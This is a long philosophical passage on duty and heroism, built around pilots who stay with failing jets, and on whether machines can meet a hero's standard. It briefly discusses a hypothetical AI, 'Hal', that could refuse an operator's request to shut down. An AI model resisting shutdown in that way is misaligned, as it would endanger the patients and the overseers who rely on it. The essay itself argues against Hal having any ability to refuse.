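Muñoz concludes that right and wrong depend on at least two things. On a popular view, these are the moral reasons for helping and the non-moral reasons that compete with them, such as the passer-by's interest in keeping his arms. Muñoz prefers to say that the passer-by has a prerogative, a right to favour himself, which can make an act permissible without making it any better. An act is then obligatory only if the reasons for it outweigh the combined reasons and prerogative behind each alternative.

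| Choice | Reasons | Prerogative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Save one | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Save both | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The reasons for saving both people (10) do not outweigh the total for doing nothing (11), so the passer-by may walk away. They do outweigh the total for saving one (5), so he must not save just one. The same reasoning applies to a pilot who gives up his chance to eject. If he can reach either an empty field or a field with one person in it, and will die either way, he must choose the empty one. His right to refuse the sacrifice does not permit him to endanger someone needlessly when he makes it.

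The numbers show that the idea is consistent, but not why the prerogative should be so large. The American philosopher John Rawls based it on the loss or risk to the person who acts, and thought that supererogatory acts would normally be duties without it. This fits the grenade case well, because a soldier who could smother the grenade without danger would have to do so. Archer thinks that such loss or risk best explains heroic acts, but doubts that it explains every supererogatory act. A small favour may involve almost none and still be optional.

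Other philosophers say that some moral reasons recommend an act without requiring it. Muñoz notes the usual objection, that this would let people leave a stranger to die even when they could save him with almost no sacrifice. Still others argue that a duty is whatever it is worth holding people accountable for doing, and that demanding too much can make people behave worse. For pilots, the size of the sacrifice seems to best explain why staying with the jet is optional. If a pilot could steer the jet away from a school and still eject safely, nobody would think he was free not to.

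Even an optional act can be one that a person should choose. In *Morally Permissible Moral Mistakes*, Harman (2016) defines a moral mistake as something that a person should not do, all things considered, for moral reasons, and argues that some moral mistakes are not wrong. On this view, a pilot who ejects over a full school might make a moral mistake without deserving blame. Such a pilot might feel regret, which this view captures better than simply telling him that he was within his rights.

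### Heroes who say they had no choice

Some philosophers deny that anyone can go beyond duty. Susan Hale argues that every morally good act is a duty, so someone who could relieve suffering in Africa with the money for a pleasant holiday ought to do so. Fritts and Miller, in *Must We Be Perfect* (2021), also argue against supererogation. They point out that a good act that isn't a duty can fall somewhat short of what duty requires rather than exceed it. A pilot who delays ejecting for a few seconds, but not long enough for the plane to miss the houses, might be an example.

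Heroes often seem to agree with Hale. Wesley Autrey jumped onto the New York subway tracks to save a man who had fallen, and held him in a gap while a train passed over them. He said he had done nothing spectacular and had just seen someone who needed help. John Weidner, who helped Jews escape from the Nazis, said he had only done his duty. Daniel Inouye, an American officer in Italy in 1945, attacked several machine-gun positions and kept directing his men after a grenade had shattered his arm. He later spoke of "my job, my obligation and my mission".

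Archer describes four ways to respond. One is to believe the heroes, who may understand morality better than onlookers do. Another is to say they are mistaken, perhaps out of modesty. A third is to say that heroes and onlookers can both be right, because people with more knowledge or a wider sense of responsibility have more demanding duties. The fourth is to say that the heroes are not talking about duty at all. Raoul Wallenberg, who saved Jews in wartime Hungary, said "I have no choice" and that he could not return to Stockholm unless he had done everything he could. Archer compares this to what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a moral incapacity. Wallenberg's character made leaving unthinkable to him, but that does not mean anyone else would have been wrong to leave.

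The view that heroes are mistaken about their duty raises a further puzzle. In *The Heroism Paradox*, Archer and Ridge (2015) imagine a "Wise Inouye" who acts the same way but correctly believes that he has gone beyond his duty. He has more moral wisdom than the real Inouye, and moral wisdom is a virtue, yet he does not seem to be the better man. Archer and Ridge suggest that the real Inouye has more moral depth. He identifies so closely with his moral goals that he does not see them as competing with his own interests, which is also why he wrongly believes he did no more than his duty.

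When people say they had to act, moral incapacity explains more of their testimony than a universal duty does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they would probably not expect everyone else to do the same, which would be strange if they were reporting a shared duty. The evidence is also selective because it comes from people who survived and gave interviews, and they would have sounded arrogant if they had praised themselves.

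Archer adds that heroes' accounts raise doubts about whether they made a sacrifice. Many people who hid Jews from the Nazis said that they could not have forgiven themselves for refusing and that helping had given them deep satisfaction, so perhaps they were not worse off overall. This is much less plausible for a pilot who dies, since he does not live to enjoy a clear conscience. Even if he could not have forgiven himself for ejecting, he still lost decades of life.

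### Ordinary virtue in extraordinary danger

In *Virtue and Heroism*, Annas (2016) thinks these difficulties come from starting with rules about what people must do. If those rules make heroism optional, we admire heroes but refuse to believe what they say about their own acts. If the rules make heroism a duty, nearly everyone is a moral failure. She prefers to start with virtue. Following Aristotle, she understands it as a settled disposition to act well for the right reasons and with the right feelings. People acquire it through practice, much as they learn a skill.

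Annas distinguishes two models of heroism from Homer's *Iliad*. Achilles, the fastest runner and best fighter, is a hero because he outdoes everyone else. Hector did not want the war and expects to lose to Achilles, but he defends his city anyway. Annas thinks ethical heroes are like Hector. Her main example is the people of Le Chambon, a small French town that sheltered Jews during the German occupation. She says they were ordinary people who, unlike most of their compatriots, remained as brave and decent as they had been in peacetime. She can therefore believe them when they say they did only what anyone should do.

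Annas's theory fits the case of a pilot, who usually becomes a hero because his engine fails rather than by setting out to be one. It also explains why training matters, since a person who has practised acting well is more likely to do so in an emergency. But throwing oneself on a grenade seems to take much more than everyday courage. If ordinary virtue requires it, Annas's theory is nearly as demanding as the ones she rejects. She says that we may not be in a position to blame people who fail under such pressure, which makes the theory less harsh but leaves open whether they failed to do what they should have done.

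### Making somebody else pay

A person can save five lives by sacrificing his own life or someone else's. Thomson's 2008 argument against turning the trolley depends on this difference. Her three-option case, in which the bystander could turn the trolley onto himself, relies on a principle that Kamm calls the Self-Cost Claim. Under this principle, other things being equal, someone who wants to do a good deed and can bear the loss it requires may do it only if he bears that loss himself.

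Thomson applied the same thought to a bystander who cannot sacrifice himself but would refuse to if he could. She argues that even a bystander who would have been willing to die may give up only his own life, because the workman on the side track has not agreed to die and has no duty to agree.

Shaver uses an example of a trivial injury to support his reply that a flaw in the person need not make the act wrong. Suppose a bystander would refuse to suffer even a blackened toenail to save five people. He could hardly feel entitled to blacken another person's toenail, but he should still do it if the five would otherwise die. Thomson might answer that people have a duty to accept a blackened toenail but not to accept death, and that nobody may impose a harm on someone when accepting it would go beyond duty. Shaver replies that we are more confident that the bystander may turn the trolley than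 that this principle is true.

Kamm adds a drowning case to her shield example. If I need my life preserver to survive, I may keep it even though five others will drown. If I don't need it, I may throw it to the five instead of to one other person, who then drowns against his will. This is letting a person die rather than killing him, and Kamm agrees that the two are morally different. But Thomson's claim about who bears the loss would forbid both, so Thomson needs another reason to object only to killing.

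These replies seem right about what the bystander may do, but Thomson's contrast still helps to explain whom people praise. Suppose a pilot turns his jet from a block of flats towards a farmhouse and ejects, and one person dies instead of 40. He may have acted correctly, but nobody would call him self-sacrificing or name a school after him. If he had stayed in the jet and steered it into an empty field, he would have given his own life to save the people in the flats, and the farmer would have lived too.

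### How rescuers say they decided

Psychologists have studied heroism partly through the Carnegie Medal, which honours civilians in the United States and Canada who take extraordinary risks to save others. According to *Psychopathy to Altruism*, 12 of the 94 recipients in 2016 died in the attempt.

*Risking Your Life without a Second Thought* (Rand and Epstein, 2014) examined published interviews in which 51 medallists explained why they had acted. The researchers paid 312 people to rate the medallists' statements from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). For comparison, they mixed in statements by people describing times in ordinary life when they had followed their intuition or reasoned carefully. The medallists' statements averaged 2.61, close to the 2.84 for the intuitive comparison statements and far from the 6.23 for the reasoned ones. About 92 per cent of the medallists'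 statements had an average rating on the intuitive side of the midpoint. One medallist, a student who had rescued a woman from a car in a flash flood, said she was thankful that she could "act and not think about it".

Most of the rescuers seem to have had time to think. Another group of people read descriptions of the emergencies and estimated how much time each rescuer had, and in 36 of the 51 cases the typical estimate was at least a minute. Rescuers with more time did not sound noticeably more reflective.

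This is fair evidence of how heroes describe their decisions but weaker evidence of how they made them, because people remember frightening events imperfectly and may think a heroic story ought to be about instinct. The study also left out everyone who considered a rescue and decided against it. If careful thought often leads people not to attempt a rescue, most of those who do attempt one will be people who didn't stop to think.

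Heroism can be admirable even when the decision is fast, because a quick response can come from years of practice rather than a reflex like blinking. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* describes a man named Frost, who acted to protect others during the terrorist attack near London Bridge in 2019. He had grown up in South Africa and taught himself to override his fear when someone else was in need. Annas would expect a virtuous person to act readily, without having to suppress contrary feelings. A pilot who turns away from houses without deliberating may likewise be showing the character he has developed.

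### What people call heroic

Kraft-Todd and Rand (2019), in *Rare and Costly Prosocial Behaviors Are Perceived as Heroic*, asked 102 people to name heroic acts and edited the answers into a list of 80. Another 205 people said whether acts from the list were heroic. The researchers then picked five acts that more than 90 per cent called heroic, such as jumping on a grenade, and five that divided opinion, such as volunteering at a soup kitchen. A third group of 101 people rated these ten acts for how common, expected, costly and beneficial they were.

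Rarity was the strongest predictor of how heroic people rated an act. With the other ratings held constant, acts rated one standard deviation more common scored 0.31 standard deviations lower for heroism, and acts rated one standard deviation higher in personal sacrifice scored 0.12 higher. Neither the benefit to others nor how much people in the community thought one should do such things made a detectable difference.

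The surprising result for benefit probably owes a lot to the wording of the question. The researchers asked about benefit and cost "in terms of money, time, effort, etc.", which is an odd way to measure saving or losing a life. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave the grenade an average benefit of 69 and the soup kitchen 66. It is hard to believe they thought saving several soldiers' lives was worth only slightly more than serving soup. The study also compared only ten acts, which the researchers chose themselves. It supports a link between heroism and rarity and, less strongly, between heroism and cost, but it does not show that people are indifferent to how much good a hero does.

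### Two pilots

In stories about heroes, saving lives, self-sacrifice, good motives and good character usually go together, so it helps to imagine cases that separate them. Suppose a pilot named Mason stays with a failing jet to keep it away from a school, and dies. He didn't know that the school had closed for the day and nobody was in danger. Another pilot, Price, has the same failure at 10,000 feet. He spends ten seconds pointing his jet out to sea and then ejects, at no extra risk to himself. If he had ejected at once, the jet would have killed 40 people.

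| If praise responded only to | Mason would deserve | Price would deserve |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | None | A great deal |
| Cost accepted | A great deal | None |
| Motive | A great deal | Some, if he was thinking of the people below |
| Character | A great deal, if he was acting in character | Some, for care and calm |

Most people would probably call Mason a hero and Price a good pilot, which suggests that the number of lives saved doesn't fully explain the praise. The Carnegie Medal is further evidence, because it also goes to people who try to save someone and fail. A better explanation would count the lives a pilot could reasonably expect to save. Mason had good reason to think there were children in the school. If he had known it was empty, his death would have been a tragic waste.

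The size of the sacrifice cannot be the whole explanation either, because a pilot who died trying to save an expensive aircraft would have given up just as much. *A Puzzle about Self-Sacrificing Altruism* (Smilansky, 2021) describes somebody who rushes into a burning house to rescue a pet hamster. The risk is enormous, but the act seems foolish. Smilansky goes much further and argues that dying to save even one ordinary stranger may be a mistake, because making the sacrifice makes the rescuer an unusually valuable person, so the world loses more than it gains. He admits that risking death to save 30 people is easier to justify.

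Smilansky acknowledges that his argument has a strange consequence. If a woman has already risked her life to save a drowning child, her heroism gives her a special reason to let the next child drown. We can avoid this by separating how much we admire a person from how much that person's life counts. Doctors do not treat the bravest patient first, and a rescuer's bravery does not require her to rank her own life above a stranger's. But Smilansky is right that a sacrifice can be noble even when it loses more than it saves.

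Motive explains why we admire Mason more than the pilot who died for his aircraft. But Price may have cared just as much about the people below, and good intentions are common. Mason's death is much stronger evidence of how much he cared, so sacrifice matters partly because it shows how strong a motive is. This is also why people want to know whether a pilot could still have ejected. If he could not, his death is not evidence of what he was willing to give up.

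Character is harder to judge from a single act. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* reports that unselfish traits were typical of the 347 people studied, all of whom had done extraordinarily altruistic things. But only 27 of them were Carnegie rescuers, and the researchers tested people after their good deeds, when the deeds themselves may have changed them. Annas mentions Oskar Schindler, who heroically saved many Jews but was otherwise a rather mediocre man. People praise Schindler without supposing that he was good in every way, so they do not seem to need proof of a fine character before they honour someone.

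Another view is that praise is a tool. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought we should consider how useful our praise will be. A society has little need to praise what people already do, but it may get more rescues if it honours the few people who attempt them. This fits the finding that rare acts seem more heroic. It also explains why honouring Mason makes sense. Nobody in his position can be sure of success, so rewarding only success might discourage people from trying.

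The usefulness of praise can help a town decide which heroes to celebrate, but it doesn't explain what makes them admirable. If praise were only a tool, air forces should celebrate Price far more than they do, because his method protects people on the ground and brings the pilot home, while stories like Mason's may encourage pilots to eject too late. Praise also encourages people partly because they believe the hero deserves it. Naming a school after a pilot would do little to encourage future pilots if everyone thought that was its only purpose.

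The best explanation seems to be that people admire someone who accepts grave harm for the sake of others and has good reason to think that doing so will help them. They also admire skill, sometimes just as much. In January 2009, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed an airliner on the Hudson River after birds disabled both engines, and all 155 people on board survived. He became one of the most famous heroes in America, though he had no way to leave the aircraft and gave up no chance of safety to save the others.

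### What the pilot's role changes

Price had a duty to point his jet out to sea. He was in command of it, the turn required no sacrifice from him, and any competent pilot would have made it. This may be why nobody would give him a medal, even though he saved 40 people. People would have been right to blame him if he had ejected without turning, but they could not have blamed a passenger who happened to know how to fly for doing the same.

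A role can also make taking some risks a duty. Firefighters often say they were only doing their job, and they are partly right, because they accepted the danger when they took the job. In Muñoz's terms, a role might shrink the prerogative to favour oneself. Suppose it falls from 10 to 5 for a firefighter at the collapsing building. The total for doing nothing then drops from 11 to 6, so saving both people, at 10, becomes a duty, although the victims and the injury are the same. It is hard to know how far a given role reduces the prerogative, and this cannot be worked out from the formula.

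If a pilot who ejects over a school is like Thomson's driver, who must give his own life rather than run down five people, he might have no prerogative to save himself. But Kamm doubts that a driver who refuses to kill someone else to save the five always treats them unjustly when the danger is largely due to factors beyond his control. Her doubt seems at least as reasonable when he would have to sacrifice his own life instead. It is less convincing when the pilot's own carelessness caused the emergency.

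A pilot's duty also depends on the rules of his job. An air force that instructs its pilots to turn towards open ground and eject in good time cannot reasonably condemn them for doing so. Under the current rules, a military pilot has a duty to turn early to protect people on the ground, and probably to accept some additional danger in doing so. Staying until he can no longer escape normally goes beyond his duty.

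We can admire Mason whether or not he went beyond his duty. Urmson thought that a doctor who stayed with his patients in a plague-stricken city, when most doctors would have fled, was a hero even though he was only doing his duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the merit of an act that goes beyond duty from the praise we give a person for how he met a challenge. If Mason's role required him to stay, his act would lose the merit of going beyond duty, but he would still have done something most people would be too frightened to do.

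## Whether a machine should be held to the hero's standard

A pilot who stays with a failing jet accepts the danger himself instead of choosing which strangers to endanger. One might argue that an account of moral decision-making is incomplete if it leaves out what he does, and that nobody should trust a machine with life-or-death decisions unless it could do the same.

Mark Laskow's *Could artificial intelligence make the moral choice?*, written for the Carnegie Hero Fund, which awards the Carnegie Medal, comes close to this argument. Laskow imagines an AI system called Hal that manages the data centre in which it runs. During a heatwave, the data centre's generators are low on diesel and the electricity grid can no longer supply the hospitals. The grid's operator asks Hal to shut down so that the patients can live. Laskow supposes that this would end Hal's consciousness, and thinks Hal's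 choice is very similar to the one Carnegie medallists faced.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Hal loses less than a medallist who drowns, since staff could presumably restart it the next day. Hal also makes a real choice only if it can refuse, and no patient would want it to be able to. A switch that cut the data centre's power automatically would protect the hospitals better.

Holding a machine to the pilot's standard could mean requiring it to bring about the same outcome, make the same sacrifice, or act for the same reason. A machine might bring about the same outcome without being capable of the other two.

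### The same outcome

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pilot's engine fails near a school. If he ejects, he has a 5 per cent chance of dying, and the empty jet has a 10 per cent chance of hitting the school and killing 50 people. If he stays and steers, his own chance of dying rises to 80 per cent, but the chance of hitting the school falls to 1 per cent. The expected numbers of deaths are

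ejecting: 0.05 + (0.10 × 50) = 5.05

staying: 0.80 + (0.01 × 50) = 1.30

Suppose that software is flying the jet and nobody is on board. One path might save the aircraft but has a 10 per cent chance of hitting the school. The other will probably destroy the aircraft but has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the school. If hitting the school would kill 50 people, the expected deaths are 5 and 0.5, so the software should give up the aircraft.

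The choice is harder if the aircraft is a pilotless air taxi, like the one in FLYING Magazine's scenario of Los Angeles in 2040. Suppose it carries four passengers who cannot leave, and each faces the same risks as the pilot: 5 per cent on one path and 80 per cent on the other.

| People on board | Expected deaths if the aircraft protects those on board | Expected deaths if it protects the school |
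|---|---|---|
| One pilot, who can eject | 5.05 | 1.30 |
| Nobody | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Four passengers | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| Four passengers, with a 5 per cent chance of hitting the school instead of 10 | 2.7 | 3.7 |

With four passengers, protecting the school still leads to fewer expected deaths, but not if the other path has only a 5 per cent chance of hitting the school. The two paths have equal expected deaths when that chance is 7 per cent, because 0.2 + (0.07 × 50) = 3.7. A planner would have to estimate the chance quite precisely, within seconds and in a damaged aircraft. It would also need to know how many people were in the school, and an estimate based on yearly averages can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. An error could needlessly expose four people to an 80 per cent risk of death. If the aircraft is empty, a similar error matters much less, because sacrificing the aircraft is better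 whenever the other path has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the school.

The totals also do not show who bears the risk. By staying, the pilot adds 0.75 expected deaths on board, all from the risk to himself, and prevents 4.5 on the ground. The air taxi prevents the same 4.5 but adds 3 expected deaths among passengers who did not choose the risk. Thomson's objection to turning the trolley onto somebody else applies here, and current rules do not require driverless cars to sacrifice their occupants. A human captain with four passengers would face the same objection, so the difficulty comes from carrying passengers rather than from using software.

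### Feats without heroes

Scheutz and Arnold (2016), in *Feats without Heroes*, think designers should aim only for the right outcome. They ask which of a robot's possible actions is best, not what virtues the robot should have.

They describe four emergencies. A robot is mending a road when a girl runs after a ball into the path of a car that cannot stop. A care robot's patient is writhing in pain a few hours before the next painkiller is due. The doctor, who has had to leave, said an early dose would do no harm but did not authorize one. A depressed man asks his domestic robot to sit by his bed all night so that he won't "do something stupid". Staying there all night would damage the robot's battery. In a subway station, a frail person falls onto the track two minutes before a train is due, and a companion robot jumps down, lifts the person to safety and prepares for the train to hit it.

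With perfect information, a robot could calculate the expected benefit of each action. In an emergency it usually cannot, so Scheutz and Arnold would have it rely on norms, which they write in the form

C → {¬}{O,P}{α,σ}

A norm specifies that in a context C, an action (α) or a state of affairs (σ) is obligatory (O) or permitted (P), or is not (¬). For a care robot, one norm could be C → ¬Pα, where α is giving medicine without a doctor's authorization. Another could be C → Oσ, where σ is the patient being free of extreme distress.

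Separating actions from states is useful for rescues. A norm requiring the girl to be safe lets the robot choose how to save her. It could block the car with its body or take off one of its limbs and use it as a tool, which nobody would ask of a human worker. A similar norm for an aircraft could require the people below to be safe and leave the software free to wreck the aircraft. A second norm could forbid the software to aim the aircraft at an occupied building.

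The care robot's two norms conflict, so the notation does not determine what the robot should do. Scheutz and Arnold suggest that relieving agony may outweigh the rule about authorization, but they acknowledge that their approach does not specify which norms to include or how to rank them. Somebody has to decide that, just as somebody has to set the weights in a cost function. If the norms are written down, an investigator can later find out which one the robot followed and which it overrode.

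Scheutz and Arnold also doubt that a robot can do more than its duty. People would call a road worker a hero for risking her life for the girl, though they might regret the sacrifice if the worker died and left behind children who depended on her. A robot has no family, feels no pain and has no personal stake in surviving, so there may be no reason for it to hold back anything that would help.

They see practical dangers in treating such a machine as a hero. Bystanders might copy the subway robot and jump after it, so it may need to warn them off while it works. People may also be so impressed by a robot's rescues that they defer to it when they should question it. These are good reasons to judge the action and not the robot. However, people rely on a human rescuer's character to predict what she will do in an emergency that no rule covers, and the builders of a robot without virtues need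 another way to predict its behavior, such as extensive testing.

Scheutz and Arnold adapt the "reasonable person" standard that courts use to assess behaviour. They suggest asking what a person with the robot's abilities, facing the same risks, should have done. By this standard, someone who could steer an empty aircraft from the ground would have no excuse for letting it hit the school to save the aircraft.

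### Whether a machine can do more than its duty

This person on the ground resembles Price, the imaginary pilot who pointed his jet out to sea before ejecting, at no extra risk to himself. If staying is optional because of the danger to the pilot, then steering away is a duty for anyone who can do it without that danger. An operator should therefore expect its empty aircraft to steer away, even when only a hero would do so in a crewed one.

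Pengelly (2023) argues in *The possibilities of machine morality* that human limits determine what people can reasonably expect of one another, and that supererogation, or going beyond one's duty, depends on those limits. Machines do not share them. He leaves open whether moral machines could exist, but argues that if a machine could go beyond its duty, the justification would have to be very different from the human one.

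One possible justification is that machines have other kinds of limits. A domestic robot that sits up all night may be unable to help its owner the next day, and a drone that crashes to avoid a cyclist may have been carrying blood to a hospital. But these harms fall on other people. If a delivery company sends its drones to search for survivors after an earthquake, it may be doing more than its duty, since it gives up income and risks the drones, but it would be strange to credit the drones for this.

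The logician Selmer Bringsjord makes room for supererogatory robots. To answer whether robots could be more moral than humans, he proposed an ethical hierarchy that runs from evil actions to heroic ones. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (2021), which draws on the hierarchy, ranks ethical obligations above legal ones, which it calls the "weakest" kind of moral obligation. One reason for going beyond the law is that a machine should still act ethically in a country with terrible laws. Bringsjord puts two levels of supererogation above both kinds of obligation. He complains that most formal logics of obligation cannot express these levels, so an engineer who uses such a logic can build a robot that meets its obligations but cannot represent actions that go beyond them.

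Bringsjord places an imaginary robot's rescue on the lower of the two levels, though he would put the same rescue by a human on the upper one. He ranks them differently because the robot lacks a certain kind of consciousness. This compromise is awkward whichever way the hierarchy ranks actions. If it ranks them by the good they do, the two rescues should be on the same level, because the victim is equally safe. If the ranking also depends on what the rescuer gives up, a robot that feels nothing has given up nothing, and it is hard to see why its rescue is beyond duty at all. Scheutz and Arnold find the hierarchy helpful for separating human heroism from the norms that robots should follow, but they think its strict reliance on duties makes it too inflexible for emergencies like theirs.

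A further difficulty is that the same act may be a duty or beyond duty, depending on the alternatives. *Accounting for Context* (2026) describes an action that seemed obligatory in simulation but became supererogatory when the system encountered an option missing from the simulation. As a remedy, the paper proposes that the system become less confident in its original verdict.

For example, suppose that in every simulation an air taxi with one passenger could only hit a school or crash into a hillside, where the passenger would probably die. It learns to choose the hillside. In a real emergency, it can also reach a nearly empty car park, where the passenger would probably live but somebody on the ground might die. Crashing into the hillside may still minimize expected deaths, but it is no longer the only defensible choice. If the software still treats it as a duty, it imposes a sacrifice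 that the passenger might have been morally free to refuse.

### The same cost

Software loses nothing in a crash. If the aircraft is empty, the cost falls on its owner and may be small compared with the benefit. Goodall used the official value of $9.4 million per death prevented. At that value, giving up a $2 million aircraft is worthwhile if it prevents more than about 0.2 expected deaths. In the school example, it prevents 4.5 expected deaths.

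A machine carrying passengers can make the hero's sacrifice only by sacrificing their lives. This might be acceptable if they had volunteered. The philosopher John Danaher considers how they might do so in *Self Sacrifice Devices and Self Driving Cars* (2019), a post on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Hin Yan Liu had imagined a chip that would signal to driverless cars not to sacrifice its wearer, though Liu did not think it was a good idea. Danaher instead imagines a chip that would signal that its wearer is willing to die if a crash is unavoidable, much as a donor card shows that someone is willing to give up their organs after death.

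Danaher finds two arguments for the device. Some people in experiments say they would rather suffer the harm themselves than impose it on somebody else, and the device would let them act on this preference. It would also allow a kind of self-sacrifice that most cultures admire. Using the device may be more attractive than forcing one moral theory on everybody, following the majority or choosing victims at random.

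He still concludes that the arguments against it are stronger. One is that committing in advance removes the spontaneity that makes self-sacrifice noble. This is not very convincing, because lifeboat volunteers also commit in advance and people admire them for it.

His worry about pressure is more serious. Where people expect men to die for women and children, a man might feel unable to refuse the device. A government might rank the wearers to decide whom a car should hit first, then move people up the list as punishment. The volunteer scheme could then become a way to direct danger at people the government considers less valuable. Hackers could also use the signals to make cars hit wearers when there was no emergency.

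The device might not work well even if everyone used it honestly. A car may be unable to hit a wearer without hitting the people next to him, who could be his children. The problem is worse in an aircraft, because everyone on board comes down together. If each of four passengers has a 50% chance of having volunteered, independently of the others, all four will be volunteers on only one flight in 16.

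Danaher also thinks people don't need a device, because a passenger could seize the steering wheel and a pedestrian could jump in front of the car. This reply doesn't work for passengers in a pilotless aircraft, who may have no controls to seize. Even so, surveys about cars suggest that few people would want to travel in a vehicle that might sacrifice them.

### The same reason

The most demanding standard would require the machine to turn away from the school because there are children inside. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a similar demand in a paper on autonomous weapons. In an earlier post, *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), Danaher explains that they were dissatisfied with existing objections to such weapons. Some depended on faults that better technology could remove, and many applied equally to driverless cars.

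Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes make moral mistakes. They also argue that even a machine that made no mistakes would not act for the right reasons, because it lacks the mental attitudes needed to treat anything as a reason. They compare such a machine to a sociopathic soldier who obeys all the laws of war but is unmoved by moral considerations. Most people would be uneasy about sending an army of such soldiers into battle, and they think we should be uneasy about autonomous weapons too. They do not think this justifies an absolute ban, since a weapon that made far fewer mistakes than soldiers might still be the better choice.

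The argument about rules is weaker now that much software learns from examples, though this doesn't guarantee good judgement either. The argument about reasons doesn't depend on how engineers build the machine, unless they one day build one with the necessary attitudes.

Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, replies that autonomous weapons should be compared with real soldiers, who sometimes kill for bad reasons. If reasons are all that matter, he would prefer ideal troops to a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason, but he would deploy that weapon rather than troops who will only probably act for the right one.

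Young's reply applies to pilots too, because some may stay mainly to save an expensive aircraft. Software has no pride or career to protect, but its designers can give it something that works like a bad motive. If they attach a large penalty to losing the aircraft, the planner may pass up an empty field and try for a runway on the far side of the school. An investigator can look up a penalty in a cost function but cannot check what a dead pilot was thinking. A learned system is harder to inspect, but its makers can still test whether it takes greater risks with people on the ground when flying a more expensive aircraft.

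The question about reasons therefore applies to the people who made the machine. Roff thinks it is absurd to say that a driverless vehicle has a moral obligation not to kill anyone, but not absurd to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

People in the school have little reason to care why an aircraft avoids them, as long as it does so reliably. The reason matters more for deciding whom to praise. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser mention a possible "merit gap", in which a machine does something admirable and nobody deserves the credit. They consider this much less serious than having nobody to blame for a disaster, and they are probably right. In many cases there will be no gap, because the engineers will deserve credit for their skill and care, though not the kind of praise that people give Hickman, since they did not risk their lives.

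People may want to blame a machine even if they would not praise it. *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, published in The Gradient, argues that military robots will certainly make mistakes, so a useful one should be able to interpret human blame and respond properly to it. Blaming a robot would then hold it to a standard by correcting its mistakes, roughly as an instructor does with a trainee. A robot could meet such a standard without having a hero's motives.

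### How people judge humans and machines

Psychologists have compared people's judgements of humans and machines that make the same decision. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report three studies of a dilemma in which four people will die unless someone sacrifices one person. Participants blamed a human more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing than for acting. When the robot looked more human, their judgements of it were closer to their judgements of a human.

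If this pattern extends to aircraft, people might blame an air taxi for protecting its four passengers but forgive a human captain for doing the same. The studies did not test this, because the machine in them sacrificed a stranger, not passengers who had trusted it to carry them safely.

The difference between humans and machines does not appear in every experiment. Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, ran three surveys about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. Launching would risk a child's life, and cancelling would risk a terrorist attack. Participants read that an AI system, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot had to decide. More than 80 per cent said that the missile should be launched, whichever was deciding. They still blamed humans and machines differently, depending on whether the strike was launched or cancelled.

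Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a human pilot as part of a social structure, such as a chain of command, and accept justifications that come with it. They are less ready to see a machine this way. After a crash, people might accept a pilot's explanation that he was following his air force's procedures, but not the same explanation from an air taxi's operator, even if the software had followed its procedures exactly.

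The results for machines include only participants who were comfortable making moral judgements about them, which was 72 per cent of those who read about the AI system and 51 per cent of those who read about the drone. The agreement about the missile therefore leaves out nearly half of the people who read about the drone, and these may be the people who think it makes no sense to hold a machine to a moral standard.

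Other research has found that people don't always want machines to save the largest number. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments in which 3,752 participants judged rescues after an accident, where doing nothing was not an option. Participants thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. This fits the view that responsibility for a danger can weaken a person's claim to protection, but it doesn't help with the air taxi, because its passengers and the children in the school are all innocent.

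Many people would prefer that machines not make such decisions at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray found this aversion in nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. It arises partly because people think machines lack a complete mind. The aversion is compatible with the other findings, since someone may object to a machine being in charge and still have a view about what it should do once it is.

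None of these experiments included a machine that destroys itself to save people. The results suggest that people would not automatically judge a pilotless aircraft by the rules they apply to pilots, but do not establish what the right rules are. People may also judge differently once they have travelled in such aircraft.

### Leaving a tragic choice to a machine

A captain who crashes with four passengers to save a school, and survives, may feel guilty for the rest of his life even if he chose correctly. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, sees this as a reason to leave some decisions to machines. He defines a tragic choice as a conflict between obligations or values that no decision can fully resolve, so whatever a person does leaves a moral stain.

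He borrows an explanation from Bernard Williams. If a man believes he got married on a Friday and then learns it was a Saturday, his first belief disappears. If he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and goes to Aruba, his wish to see New York remains as a regret. Williams thought moral conflicts were like this conflict between wishes. A doctor who can save only one of two patients still feels an obligation to the other after choosing.

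Danaher thinks people cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that there is no conflict, by passing the decision to somebody else, or by deciding and living with the result. Passing it on often just moves the distress to another person. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that other users don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so people suffer less if it makes the decision. But Danaher argues that we get this benefit only if we don't then look for a person to hold responsible for the choice. He would therefore accept some responsibility gaps, where a machine causes an outcome and nobody is responsible for it.

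The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci denies that people can get rid of responsibility by delegating a choice to a machine. On his view, hospital managers who let a machine divide their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had divided it themselves. Danaher replies that choosing to delegate is different from making the tragic choice. Two farmers who cannot agree how to divide a field may be right to ask an arbitrator, even if no division would be fair to both. He adds that it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice.

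Companies may also use machines to hide their own responsibility. When critics discovered that Facebook's software had helped advertisers to target anti-Semites, the company blamed the complexity of its algorithm. Danaher responds that before delegating a decision, people should openly discuss whether it is really tragic and whether the machine is reliable enough. He suggests that public insurance funds could compensate people for unexpected harm.

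These safeguards would need to be strict for aircraft, because few of the decisions that lead to a crash are tragic. The mistakes behind the crashes at Caparica and in San Diego came before the last few seconds, and letting software control the aircraft in those seconds would not excuse such mistakes.

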